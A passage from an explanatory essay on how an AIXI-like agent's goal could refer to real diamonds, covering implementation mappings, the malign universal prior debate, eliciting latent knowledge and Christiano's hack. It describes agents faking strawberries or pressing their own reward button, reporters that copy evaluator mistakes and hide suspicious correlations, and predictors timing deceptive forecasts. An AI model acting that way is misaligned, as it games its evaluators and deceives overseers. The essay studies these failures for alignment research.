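Chalmers replies that a genuine implementation must also match what the machine would have done in other circumstances. If the machine has a rule for a state that never came up, the object must have a corresponding state that would have led to the right successor. Putnam's mapping covers only the history that actually occurred. Bishop rejects this requirement in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, but that dispute is about whether computation can explain minds. AIXI has to compare actions it will never take, so W must also be correct for those actions.

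Chalmers shows that this stricter test is still too weak. If a system records all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, the system counts as implementing every finite-state machine that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. For example, one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives. Another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we add a record and a dial to the first machine, it counts as testing for primes.

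This is possible because every sequence of inputs leaves the record in a different state. We can run the prime-testing machine on each sequence and let the resulting record stand for the state the machine reaches. The dial supplies extra states to match any that the machine would not reach from its usual starting point.

The same construction works for the closed box. Suppose we add a log of the agent's actions to the lookup table. We can read the log "wait, wait" as "diamond", because the bit program has a diamond after those actions, and "wait, press" as "no diamond". Under this mapping, the table counts as the bit program. If we read both logs as "no diamond", it counts as the vanishing program instead.

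The example also shows that W must depend on how programs encode their states. Suppose we add the same log to the bit program and the vanishing program. Each sequence of actions now leads to its own state in each program, so we can pair their reachable states one to one. Paired states print the same image and lead to paired successors. A rule that treated all encodings alike would have to find the same number of diamonds in both programs, and would be wrong about one of them. A correct rule must therefore favour some encodings over others. But a rule tied to a single encoding, such as a 1 in cell 7, gives wrong answers for every program that uses a different one. A workable rule has to accept several encodings but not all of them, and someone has to decide which.

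### Which mappings should count?

Chalmers's answer is the combinatorial state automaton, a machine whose state is a list of components, like the cells of a tape, with a rule for how each component depends on the others. An object implements it only if each component has its own physical region and the regions follow the rule for every combination of component values, including combinations that never occur.

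This test is hard to pass when the target has a rich structure. In a program that models a diamond atom by atom, changing the position of one atom affects its neighbours in a definite way. A log of button presses has no separate part for each atom, so it fails the test. But the test rules out little when the target is simple. If all we require of a "diamond" is one component that switches off for good when the agent presses a button, then a record of whether the agent has pressed the button will pass the test.

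One of two gaps Chalmers acknowledges is that the test still accepts some false implementations, in which every part keeps a record of every other part. With three parts, such a system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No realistic physical object could grow like that, so Chalmers leaves the problem for future work. The problem is harder to set aside for AIXI, because its programs have unlimited tapes and the universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for the memory it uses. The simpler version of AIXI-tl excludes systems that outgrow its limit, since a program can't fill more than t cells in t steps.

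The second gap is that the test may reject genuine implementations. A computer with virtual memory moves data around and keeps track of it with pointers, so an item has no fixed region. A short program that predicts well could easily do the same with its atoms, or store them in compressed form. If W required one fixed region for each atom, it would miss the diamonds in such a program. This gap matters more to a diamond maximiser than the first, because the programs the test excludes may be among the best predictors.

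The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several other restrictions that philosophers have proposed. Jack Copeland objects to mappings that someone builds after choosing the computation, because that person then does the computing. His objection applies to the log of actions, which we could interpret only by running the bit program ourselves. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini require that a physical state give no more information about the future of the computation than the computational state it stands for does. The lookup table fails this test, because we can infer from a count of 50 that the "diamond" is about to disappear, but we can't infer that from the word "diamond" alone.

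Millhouse proposes favouring mappings that a short program can carry out. This proposal seems the easiest to turn into a rule for W, because reading cell 7 takes only a few instructions, while a mapping for the log must include the bit program's rules. But the length of the mapping depends on the programming language, and the designers would still have to supply a description of diamond for it to map to.

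Researchers studying neural networks have run into a more exact form of the same problem. To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, they replace part of its internal activity with the activity from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm so that the two match perfectly. For a language task, the paper also reports mappings that gave perfect scores on this test to networks with random weights, which cannot do the task.

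The proof depends on allowing mappings of any complexity, and it does not hold if researchers use only linear mappings, which combine the network's values in weighted sums. But Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be. A designer of W faces the same choice and has to avoid a rule so permissive that it finds diamonds everywhere or so strict that it misses real ones.

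### Decoding one program at a time

Particular programs can still be easy to decode. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with a neural network of 13 variables. It implements a small circuit with four inputs, each either 0 or 1, and one of the circuit's first steps is to check whether inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal. The network works in layers, and no single variable in its first hidden layer holds the answer. Instead, two of them hold

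$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(0,\,x_2-x_1).$$

The first two hidden variables are both 0 if the inputs match, and exactly one of them is 1 if they don't. So at this stage, the network represents a match by these two variables being equal. Anyone who has the weights can work this out, and can confirm it by changing the two variables and watching the output. But the rule "compare the first two hidden variables" may not work for another network, where those variables could mean something else.

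The inverted program is even easier to interpret. Cell 7 contains a 0 when the camera shows the diamond at the first step, and the cell changes permanently when the agent presses the button. A designer who could watch the program run would soon guess how the cell represents the diamond. Undecidability doesn't prevent this either. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but a designer can still be right about a particular one.

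Designers could write a W that counts diamonds in every format they understand and returns 0 for all other programs, whatever the agent does. Since programs that always score 0 don't affect the choice, the agent would choose its actions using only the readable programs. This would work well if those programs had most of the weight. If they had only a millionth of it, the agent would base every decision on hypotheses it considered almost certainly false. The universal prior doesn't prevent this, because a program's weight depends only on its length and its percepts.

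## Could the best predictor be a simulation of another universe?

A program can predict AIXI's percepts well without simulating the world that AIXI's camera is in. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that simulates another large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves. The program locates this civilisation, intervenes in the simulation to pass it AIXI's past percepts, gives it a motive to predict the next ones, and prints the civilisation's predictions.

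What the program knows about AIXI's world is then in the civilisation's thoughts. To count the real diamonds, W would have to:

1. read the program and recognise that it is running a universe
2. decode how the work tape represents that universe, whose physics may be unlike ours
3. find the superintelligence there
4. decode its thought processes
5. find its concept of diamond, if it has one
6. find its figure for the amount of diamond in AIXI's world, if it has worked one out.

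The last step can fail even if all the others succeed. A civilisation that has to forecast images of a locked box needs to know what the lid looks like, but not whether the diamond inside still exists. W would also have to ignore any diamonds in the civilisation's own universe.

Such programs matter to AIXI only if they are short enough to have significant weight. Yudkowsky says only that one of them may be a good predictor. The argument that they have a lot of weight comes from a 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on what the universal prior looks like. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expands that argument.

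### Why the program might be short

The universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time. Xu lists four programs that would predict what a person types next. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, the second the whole Earth, the third the universe from its beginning, and the fourth a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. Simulating our universe takes far more computation than simulating the Earth, but the program may well be shorter, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. Much of the program's length would be needed to specify which person's typing to predict.

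To show how an indirect description can be the shortest, Xu invents a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. A 1,000-letter program then takes 10,000 letters. But Python's `exec` command runs quoted text as a program, so a programmer can type its four letters ten times each, put the original program in quotes, and use only about 1,040 letters. Similarly, the shortest description of AIXI's percepts might work by describing another universe that is easier to describe in AIXI's language.

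Christiano's program, unlike Yudkowsky's, needs no instructions for finding and motivating the civilisation. It specifies some simple laws of physics and runs them for a very long time. Life evolves and spreads, and eventually a civilisation works out that a short program could generate its universe. Some short programs run that universe and print what happens at one easily described place in it, so the civilisation can affect the universal prior by controlling such places. If people in other universes use the prior to make important decisions, the civilisation has a reason to predict what those people will observe and write the predictions where a short program would read them. In Xu's example, the decision is which computer program to run next, and a civilisation that controlled it could have itself re-created in the other universe.

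### Counting the bits

We can compare this program with a direct model, which simulates AIXI's own universe and reads off what reaches the camera. The comparison below adapts one by Wei Dai that Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Let P be the physics of AIXI's universe, I its starting conditions and c the location of the camera. K(I | P) is the length of the shortest description of I for a reader who already has P. The length of a direct model is then roughly

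$$K(P)+K(I\mid P)+K(c\mid P,I).$$

The other program has its own physics P′ and starting conditions I′, and reads from an output channel d, such as one cell of a grid sampled at regular intervals. The civilisation may broadcast many sequences, of which a fraction f match AIXI's percepts, so the program also has to pick out the right one:

$$K(P')+K(I'\mid P')+K(d\mid P',I')+\log_2\frac{1}{f}.$$

Xu estimates the first three of these terms for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have expressed the rule in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu takes the lowest figure, because civilisations can concentrate on the languages that favour them. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in an 8-by-8 square, which takes 8 bytes to describe, and choosing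 a cell and a sampling interval might take 2 more. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

Nobody knows whether an 8-by-8 pattern can lead to intelligent life. Xu also compares these figures with the roughly one million bytes it might take to identify an important decision made with the universal prior. This comparison makes a program that simulates another universe look shorter than it is, because the program still has to produce AIXI's sequence rather than someone else's.

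The result therefore depends heavily on f. As an invented example, suppose a direct model takes 700 bits. If the civilisation broadcasts 2⁶⁰ sequences equally, the detour takes 128 + 60 = 188 bits and has 2⁵¹² times as much weight as the direct model. If it broadcasts 2⁶⁰⁰ sequences, the detour takes 728 bits, and the direct model has about 270 million times as much weight. Since each bit changes the weight by a factor of two, the two weights are unlikely to be close.

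Picking out AIXI's sequence may take the civilisation fewer bits than a direct model needs to locate the camera. Christiano argues, in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), that the bits the civilisation needs depend only on the number of predictions it wants to influence. Wyeth explains why this number could be small. Under the universal prior, AIXI's percepts need not come from a machine that makes decisions. They could come from the inside of a star or from a random cloud of dust, so a direct model needs bits to specify a sensor on a robot. A civilisation that cares only about decision-makers would never broadcast what happens inside a star.

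Xu calls this saving the anthropic update. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the civilisation's own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all other universes and decisions would save the civilisation about 30 to 40 bits. Cohen objects that if a civilisation targets very few sequences, it will probably miss any particular one. Another civilisation might target that sequence, but specifying such a civilisation takes extra bits.

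Most of this debate concerns pure prediction, but AIXI's programs also take actions as input. A program that ignored the actions would predict the same rewards whatever AIXI did, so it could not affect AIXI's choice. Both the direct model and the simulation of another universe therefore need extra bits to specify where the actions enter. In the direct model they enter at the robot's motors, and in the simulation somewhere the civilisation can observe.

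### Honest and deceptive civilisations

W cannot read the program, whatever the civilisation wants. The civilisation's members might enjoy forecasting and always do their best, a possibility Xu considers for decisions that no one has a motive to influence. AIXI could then earn as much reward as it would with a direct model, because it needs only accurate forecasts. But a diamond maximiser would still be unable to count diamonds.

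Deliberate bias is another problem, and it is why Xu calls the prior malign. A civilisation with its own aims could predict accurately until its predictions carried enough weight, then give a false forecast when an important decision came up.

The guarantee that Solomonoff's predictor makes few mistakes doesn't rule this out. Sterkenburg states the guarantee in terms of log loss, which charges a predictor −log₂ p whenever it gave probability p to the bit that actually came next. For any program q in the mixture and any sequence x,

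$$L_\xi(x)-L_q(x)\le\ell(q),$$

where L is the total loss so far. If a 700-bit direct model predicts everything correctly, its loss is zero, so the mixture can never lose more than 700 bits. But if deceptive programs have 99.9 per cent of the weight when they give a false forecast, the mixture loses only about 10 bits. The bound would allow this to happen about 70 times, and it puts no limit on when. The false forecast eliminates the programs that made it, but not those whose civilisations are waiting for a later decision. A commenter on Wyeth's post makes this point about timing, and adds that false forecasts about actions the agent is unlikely to take may never come to light. A civilisation could predict a reward of 0 for every action except the one it wants, just as the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does.

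David Matolcsi argues that deliberate bias doesn't depend on the universal prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), humanity asks an honest superintelligent forecaster whether humanity's president will later approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to them. The forecaster reasons that it is probably in one of many low-compute simulations run by beings who want to influence forecasters like it. If humanity gives in, it expects these beings to show it a president who approves, so it recommends giving in.

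Matolcsi argues mainly that the humans asked for a probability when they should have cared about expected value. A decision usually matters far more if the world is real than if it is a small simulation that someone will soon switch off. A diamond maximiser would make this correction automatically if W could read its hypotheses, because few diamonds are at stake in a small simulation. But W can't read them, and the correction might not be enough anyway, because the beings outside could offer to make diamonds in their own, much larger universe.

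### What the inhabitants could know

Cohen's main objection is that the inhabitants can't find out how their universe affects the program's output. A Turing machine writes its predictions on an output tape that it never reads back, so nothing on that tape affects the simulated world. For every machine that prints a 1 in some circumstance, an equally simple machine prints a 0 instead. Cohen considers a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Even if the inhabitants knew everything else about the machine, they would have 3⁸⁰ possibilities to choose from, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Cohen doubts that reasonable beings would spend resources on such a guess.

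Christiano replies that only the comparison with a direct model matters. The people who built AIXI's camera didn't know how a Turing machine would read it either, and they weren't trying to make it easy to read. In the Game of Life, for instance, data on a moving hard disk would be a complicated pattern of cells, and extracting it would take a long set of extra instructions. A civilisation that understood its physics could put its message somewhere much simpler to read from, and in many places at once. Allowing for a possible swap of 0 and 1 adds one bit to both models.

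The civilisation also wouldn't have to give up much weight. If it acted with a probability of only 1 per cent, it would lose about 7 bits. If it started with 1,000 times the weight of the direct model, halving its probability of acting would reduce its share only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. Cohen isn't persuaded, because an agent that doubts a plan will work doesn't normally flip a coin and then act as if it were sure.

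A related difficulty is that the simplest channel in the Game of Life might be a cell read from the first step, long before anyone could control it. Xu answers that a direct model also needs a starting time, since the camera appears late in history, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions. But according to Wyeth, the starting time could still need a long description if life evolves slowly.

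The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The universal prior is incomputable, so simulated beings can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They could search for people who use an approximation, but that approximation would have to run the program the searchers live in. Each simulation within a simulation runs more slowly than the one around it, because it also has to compute irrelevant galaxies. By the time the searchers' simulation reached the moment when someone reads their output, that moment would be in their own past. Practical approximations also tend to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is very slow.

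A commenter replies that one can influence a process without simulating it. An expert advising a government can guess whom the government will trust without cloning the government. In response, nostalgebraist compares this approximation to calculating the forces on an aeroplane's wing without including the thin layer of air next to it, which gives badly wrong results. A small error might matter just as much when the prior contains beings who are themselves reasoning about the prior.

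This objection applies most strongly to AIXI itself, because no program can simulate a world that contains AIXI. A civilisation could reason about AIXI only abstractly, as people do when they prove theorems about it. This makes it harder to time a deception well, but an honest civilisation could still predict the percepts if it received them as input.

### Do direct models win on length?

Cohen gave Christiano rough estimates, in bits, of what a deceptive civilisation requires. He thought the range had a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach after another hour's thought.

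| What the program needs | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| The civilisation guesses a channel correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| It decides to broadcast sequences that matter to decision-makers | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to deceive them | 5 | 1–12 |

These add up to 96 bits. Cohen compares them with a program that searches possible universes for sequences that matter to decision-makers and prints those, with no civilisation in charge of the output. Both programs would need the same number of bits to single out AIXI's camera, so those bits cancel. Cohen puts the search program at 30 bits, which would give it about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much weight as the deceptive civilisation.

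Christiano thinks a search for messages that civilisations left on purpose would be shorter than a search for important decisions, and that it would replace at least the first three rows. Cohen accepted that this would save a lot and lowered the estimate for guessing a channel from 40 bits to 25, but thought the two searches were probably within 8 to 15 bits of each other. A gap of that size is a factor of 256 to about 33,000, and Christiano and Cohen disagree about which side it favours. Christiano's main doubt is whether any sophisticated civilisation would want to do this.

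If Cohen is right, the forecasts are probably not manipulated, but finding a diamond is no easier for W. The winning program searches through universes and prints a sequence from one of them, so W would have to find the right universe inside the search before it could look for a diamond.

Xu also considers the objection that a program which predicts well and then deceives must be longer than one which only predicts well. This would be true if the programmer had to specify when to deceive, but here the civilisation chooses the moment itself. Wyeth thinks the timing still makes the program longer. If the civilisation runs many simulations of AIXI's world and interferes with them at different moments, a program has to specify which simulation it reads from, and so which moment. Few moments have short descriptions. Of the first trillion steps, for example, only about one in a million can have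 a description shorter than 20 bits. As the moments with short descriptions pass without interference, the deceptive programs lose weight, though Wyeth expects this to take many years. Wei Dai had suggested that the civilisation could keep its weight by ending each simulation after interfering and starting a new one from an untouched copy.

Wyeth once rejected Christiano's argument and now sees no obvious logical flaw in it, but still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have plenty of computing power, and contain beings who care a great deal about influencing other universes. Those beings might also have to coordinate with rivals. Xu replies that the simplest universe may have most of the influence, or that 100 equal rivals could each act 1 per cent of the time.

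None of these arguments is a proof. The bit counts are guesses, and even small errors in them would change the odds enormously. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 but gives no settled answer.

### How much of the case against AIXI depends on this

The case against AIXI as a diamond maximiser depends very little on simulated civilisations. Yudkowsky introduces that example with "Maybe", after arguing that AIXI treats its hypotheses as black boxes. That argument already applies to ordinary programs, such as the inverted program in the closed-box example.

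Limiting the running time would not restore readability either. AIXI-tl's limit of t steps would probably rule out simulating a universe in which life has to evolve, but a commenter on Wyeth's post points out that such a limit usually rules out simulating our own universe too. The commenter suggests that the best remaining program might be a more efficient learning algorithm that finds patterns in the percepts. W would then have to find the diamonds in whatever that algorithm had learned.

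Simulated civilisations matter more to designers who hope that the best predictors will be readable models of physics. If Christiano is right, direct models may have only a tiny share of the weight, however well the designers understand them. A W that returned 0 for every unreadable program would at least stop deceptive forecasts from affecting the agent's choice. But the program might represent the civilisation's universe as atoms in a format that W can read, and W would then count the diamonds in that universe instead of ours.

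## Does learning the goal from examples avoid the problem?

The designers have so far had to write W by hand, before the agent has observed anything. People instead learn what a diamond is from examples. A child sees a few diamonds, hears the word and works out what it refers to, and the word still refers to the same stones after the child has studied chemistry. If an agent could learn its goal this way, the designers might not need a rule for reading work tapes.

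Arbital's page about ontology identification describes an agent that asks its programmers for help when its goal becomes unclear. If the agent defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms and then discovers that the world consists of quantum fields, it may no longer know whom to ask. A commenter on the page objects that serious proposals define the agent's behaviour through what it perceives, rather than defining programmers in terms of a particular physics. The process that first taught the agent the word "programmer" can teach it the word again under the new physics. More likely, the commenter argues, the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its physics and even help shape the new theory.

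In a follow-up comment six months later, the commenter calls the whole problem "an artifact of the toy example", arguing that diamond is so easy to define that researchers are tempted to specify a model of the world and say which part of it is diamond. The commenter considers this approach an obvious dead end for human values and an almost equally obvious one for diamonds. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection and thought it serious. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute is now called, gave a subtler justification when pressed, but the commenter knew of no published version. The commenter also concedes that getting agents to care about things in the real world does seem to be a real problem.

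The objection is right that labelled examples don't depend on a particular theory of physics. A set of labelled photographs from 1900 would have been just as useful after the discovery of the atomic nucleus, while a W that counted indivisible atoms would not. But the agent still has to infer from the labels what they refer to.

### What the labels fit

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* tests the idea in a thought experiment about strawberries. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam. A second person, the labeller, presses a button when they see a strawberry there. After training, the AI itself has to get a strawberry onto the pedestal. Buying one would produce a positive label, but so would making a plastic strawberry that fools the labeller, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

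The training examples don't rule out the fakes, because each label is the last step in a long causal chain. A farm grows the strawberry, someone carries it to the pedestal, and the labeller sees it, recognises it and presses the button. The designers want the goal to refer to the strawberry, but the labels may fit "things from a strawberry farm", "things that make the labeller think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed" just as well.

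Concepts near the end of the chain can fit the labels better. Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A concept of strawberries can't predict that label, but a model of the control room might. A concept based on the button also loses no information about strawberries, since strawberries affect the button too.

For diamonds, we can measure this advantage in bits. Suppose 1 per cent of the stones are cubic zirconia, and the labeller always takes them for diamonds but makes no other mistakes. One hypothesis predicts the label from whether the stone is a diamond, and allows a 1 per cent chance of error. Its average log loss is

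$$-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx 0.081\ \text{bits per label}.$$

A second hypothesis models the labeller and predicts every label correctly, but is 1,000 bits longer. After 5,000 labels, the diamond hypothesis has lost about 404 bits and still has 2⁵⁹⁶ times the weight of the labeller hypothesis. Their weights are equal at about 12,400 labels. After 20,000, the labeller hypothesis has 2⁶¹⁶ times the weight of the diamond hypothesis. If the labeller never made a mistake, neither hypothesis would lose any bits, and the diamond hypothesis would always have more weight.

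A stronger preference for short hypotheses would delay the change but might not prevent it. If hypotheses can assign probabilities, the universal mixture with its ordinary weights is itself a short hypothesis. It would learn to predict the labeller's mistakes with only the ordinary penalty on longer hypotheses.

AIXI may not give the diamond hypothesis any advantage. The labels are part of its percepts, and its programs must also predict everything else the camera shows. A program that simulates the whole room already simulates the labeller, so it can take the label from the simulated button. A program in which the stone determined the label directly would need an extra rule to bypass the labeller. The convergence theorem then guarantees that AIXI will learn to predict what the labeller will press along the course of action AIXI takes. An agent that tries to maximise those presses is ordinary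 AIXI with a human judge controlling its reward.

The same thing can happen with words. People use some procedure to judge whether a thing is a tree, and a language model that predicts their writing benefits from learning that procedure. But as *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out, learning the procedure is different from learning what is actually a tree, and training on internet text gives the model no incentive to learn the latter.

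A cautious learner could refuse to go beyond its examples. *Implications of automated ontology identification* describes two situations with identical labelled examples but different correct answers to a new case. A learner that must never wrongly say yes has to say no to that case. Arbital describes a conservative agent that buys the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket every time. This might be acceptable for one strawberry, but a diamond maximiser would have to give up most of its goal, because turning the universe into diamond means making diamonds in ways and places that nobody has labelled.

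The agent could instead ask the designers which concept they meant, but it has to describe the alternatives to them. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether plastic counts, the labeller presses the button. If it presses the button itself as a test, the result supports the hypothesis that the goal is "whatever gets the button pressed".

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) generalize the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* by asking how to train a model to report information it has about events that its cameras don't show. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A trained predictor uses recent camera images and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the video that will follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, and carries them out.

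Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the video after such a trick, its internal state must in some sense contain information about the trick. The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads that internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened.

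To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables like the one Hibbard's agent learned. They then compare two reporters:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
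- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If a thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In the easy cases both are right, so they get the same training score. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

The direct translator does the same job as W, and the examples were supposed to remove the need to write W by hand. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model and the difficulty is matching that model to the human one. They say researchers at MIRI were interested in this problem long before they were. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of eliciting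 latent knowledge.

### Better examples and better penalties

A person could improve the examples by operating the vault, trying to fool the people watching, and then labeling the result truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives the wrong answer, but one that imitates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.

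AI assistants could help people learn the physics. However, training a network to predict events may take much less computation than finding an explanation people can understand, so the network's predictions could still rely on physics that people don't understand. People could also adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best, but that net might not contain a variable for diamonds, in which case they wouldn't know how to locate the diamond in it.

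Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that might favour the direct translator when both reporters answer every training question correctly. The table lists three of these penalties and a reward for variable answers, which comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| Rule for choosing a reporter | Why it might favour the direct translator | How a bad reporter could still win |
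|---|---|---|
| Penalise complexity | It translates a few concepts and needs no complete model of a person | With a large enough predictor, the translation is more complex than the model of a person |
| Penalise computing time | It reuses what the predictor has already worked out | Searching a huge predictor can take longer than simulating a person's reasoning |
| Penalise working with many predictors | Its translation fits only one predictor | It memorises the right predictor and answers nonsensically for any other |
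| Reward variable answers | Its answers depend on facts the video doesn't show | It uses the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video |

Another penalty applies to suspicious patterns across many cases. Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and a harmless-looking pattern of memory access can corrupt the camera. When this pattern occurs, the predictor gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance of a successful defence, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know what the pattern does and give tampering and a successful defence a 1 per cent chance each.

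Whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator therefore assigns equal probability to the two explanations. It reports tampering in about 25 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in another 25 per cent, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a safe diamond in 1 per cent, with no such tendency for one report to exclude the other. A person could notice this difference and penalise the human simulator. But a more elaborate reporter could search for correlations that people would find suspicious and adjust its answers to hide them. It might do this with little computation by using a model of intermediate size instead of running the full predictor many times.

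These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, and in 2021 they were optimistic about significant progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later tried to identify hidden structure from the reason certain outputs of a model are correlated. Its post *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in Conway's Game of Life. The post suggests that the same approach would apply to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

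### Whether training can guarantee honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about training on feedback. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which, with separate nodes for the agent's decisions and rewards. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model. The evaluator rewards the answer it considers most probable. An agent that always gives that answer is an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

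In the first theorem, the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, and every agent that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. In the second theorem, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method has no bias among agents that do equally well in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator.

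The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest agent, and it doesn't cover methods that choose between agents by their complexity or by inspecting their internals. The universal prior also takes complexity into account, giving shorter programs more weight, although this may not help the diamond hypothesis.

The results also go further than the SmartVault example because they don't depend on a mismatch of ontologies. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and the agent can still learn the evaluator's opinion instead of the truth. A readable hypothesis space would therefore not make labels safe by itself. The designers would also have to use it to tell the agent which variable the labels are about.

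Researchers were still designing training methods around this distinction in 2026. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the direct translator and the human simulator to introduce a method that trains a language model under many levels of oversight quality and tells it which level applies. The hope is that, in use, the model will answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model generalizing correctly to an evaluator better than any it met in training.

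### Diamonds as the causes of diamond pictures

Arbital also suggests defining diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. The agent would infer what caused its training images and try to make more of it. A photograph of a diamond held in front of the camera would not count, because real diamonds caused the training images. This proposal requires a model in which the designers can identify causes, such as a causal network. AIXI's programs need not have identifiable causes.

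Even in a readable model, a picture has many causes. Pressure deep in the Earth formed the stone, a miner dug it up, a lamp lit it, and the camera's sensor turned the light into pixels. The designers could rule out some of these causes by varying the examples, using laboratory-grown diamonds to exclude the mine and a second camera to exclude a particular sensor. But a person's decision to present the object as a diamond is also a cause of every example, and if that person can be fooled, varying the lamps and cameras won't remove the problem.

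In the strawberry example, Arbital considers a rule that the learned connection between object and label must not pass through the labeller. The algorithm would treat the labeller's mind as too complicated, or too late in the causal chain, to be part of the concept. A capable learner might get around this rule by attributing very complicated properties to the object. For example, "has a shape and colour that would convince this particular person" is formally a property of a strawberry, but it contains a model of the labeller.

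The algorithm could stop the concept from becoming more complex once it works well enough, or collect everything it learns about the labeller in one part of the model. According to Arbital, such methods might succeed. Both require the designers, or an algorithm they write, to recognise which part of the model describes the object and which describes the labeller.

### Christiano's hack

Defining a goal by the causes of percepts also creates a security problem, which Arbital calls "Christiano's hack". Distant superintelligences that the agent never meets attack it by deciding to simulate many agents like it, each with the same percepts and memories as the real one. The real agent is intelligent enough to predict this decision, so it has to consider whether it is in one of the simulations.

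Suppose the agent expects 999 simulated copies of itself for every real agent and can't tell which it is. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, it assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to being simulated. The most probable cause of its diamond pictures is then something in the attackers' computer. The attackers choose that cause, and therefore what the agent's goal refers to. This only requires the agent to predict what they will do, so they don't have to send it a message or interfere with a camera.

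Every forecast can be correct here, whereas the deceptive civilisations in the debate about the universal prior have to give the agent a false one. Adding more training pictures would not help, because the simulated agents would remember the same pictures.

The universal prior doesn't assume that all copies count equally. Like the civilisations in that debate, the attackers would need places that are easy to describe, not just many copies. The agent could also average over the possible causes instead of choosing the most probable one, so that a small lead in probability wouldn't decide the whole goal. But the attackers' version would still be weighted in the goal by its probability. Arbital recommends asking the programmers about such ambiguities instead of optimising a mixture.

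The standard diamond maximiser task excludes other agents of the same kind, so the attack is mainly a concern for designs meant for a less restricted world. Arbital's warning applies only to an agent advanced enough to model distant superintelligences. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable universe that contains such superintelligences, and the designers could exclude those hypotheses only if they could recognise them.

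## Can a hypothesis language express everything and still keep out unreadable hypotheses?

Hibbard could attach a goal to a hidden variable because the agent wrote its models in a language that listed every variable. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests giving an AIXI-like agent a language with the same advantage. The designers would replace the set of all programs with a narrower class of hypotheses and spread the starting probabilities over that class. The result is a transparent prior if every hypothesis has a known format, so that the designers can write a W that reads it, and if, for every computable sequence of observations, the class contains a hypothesis that predicts it.

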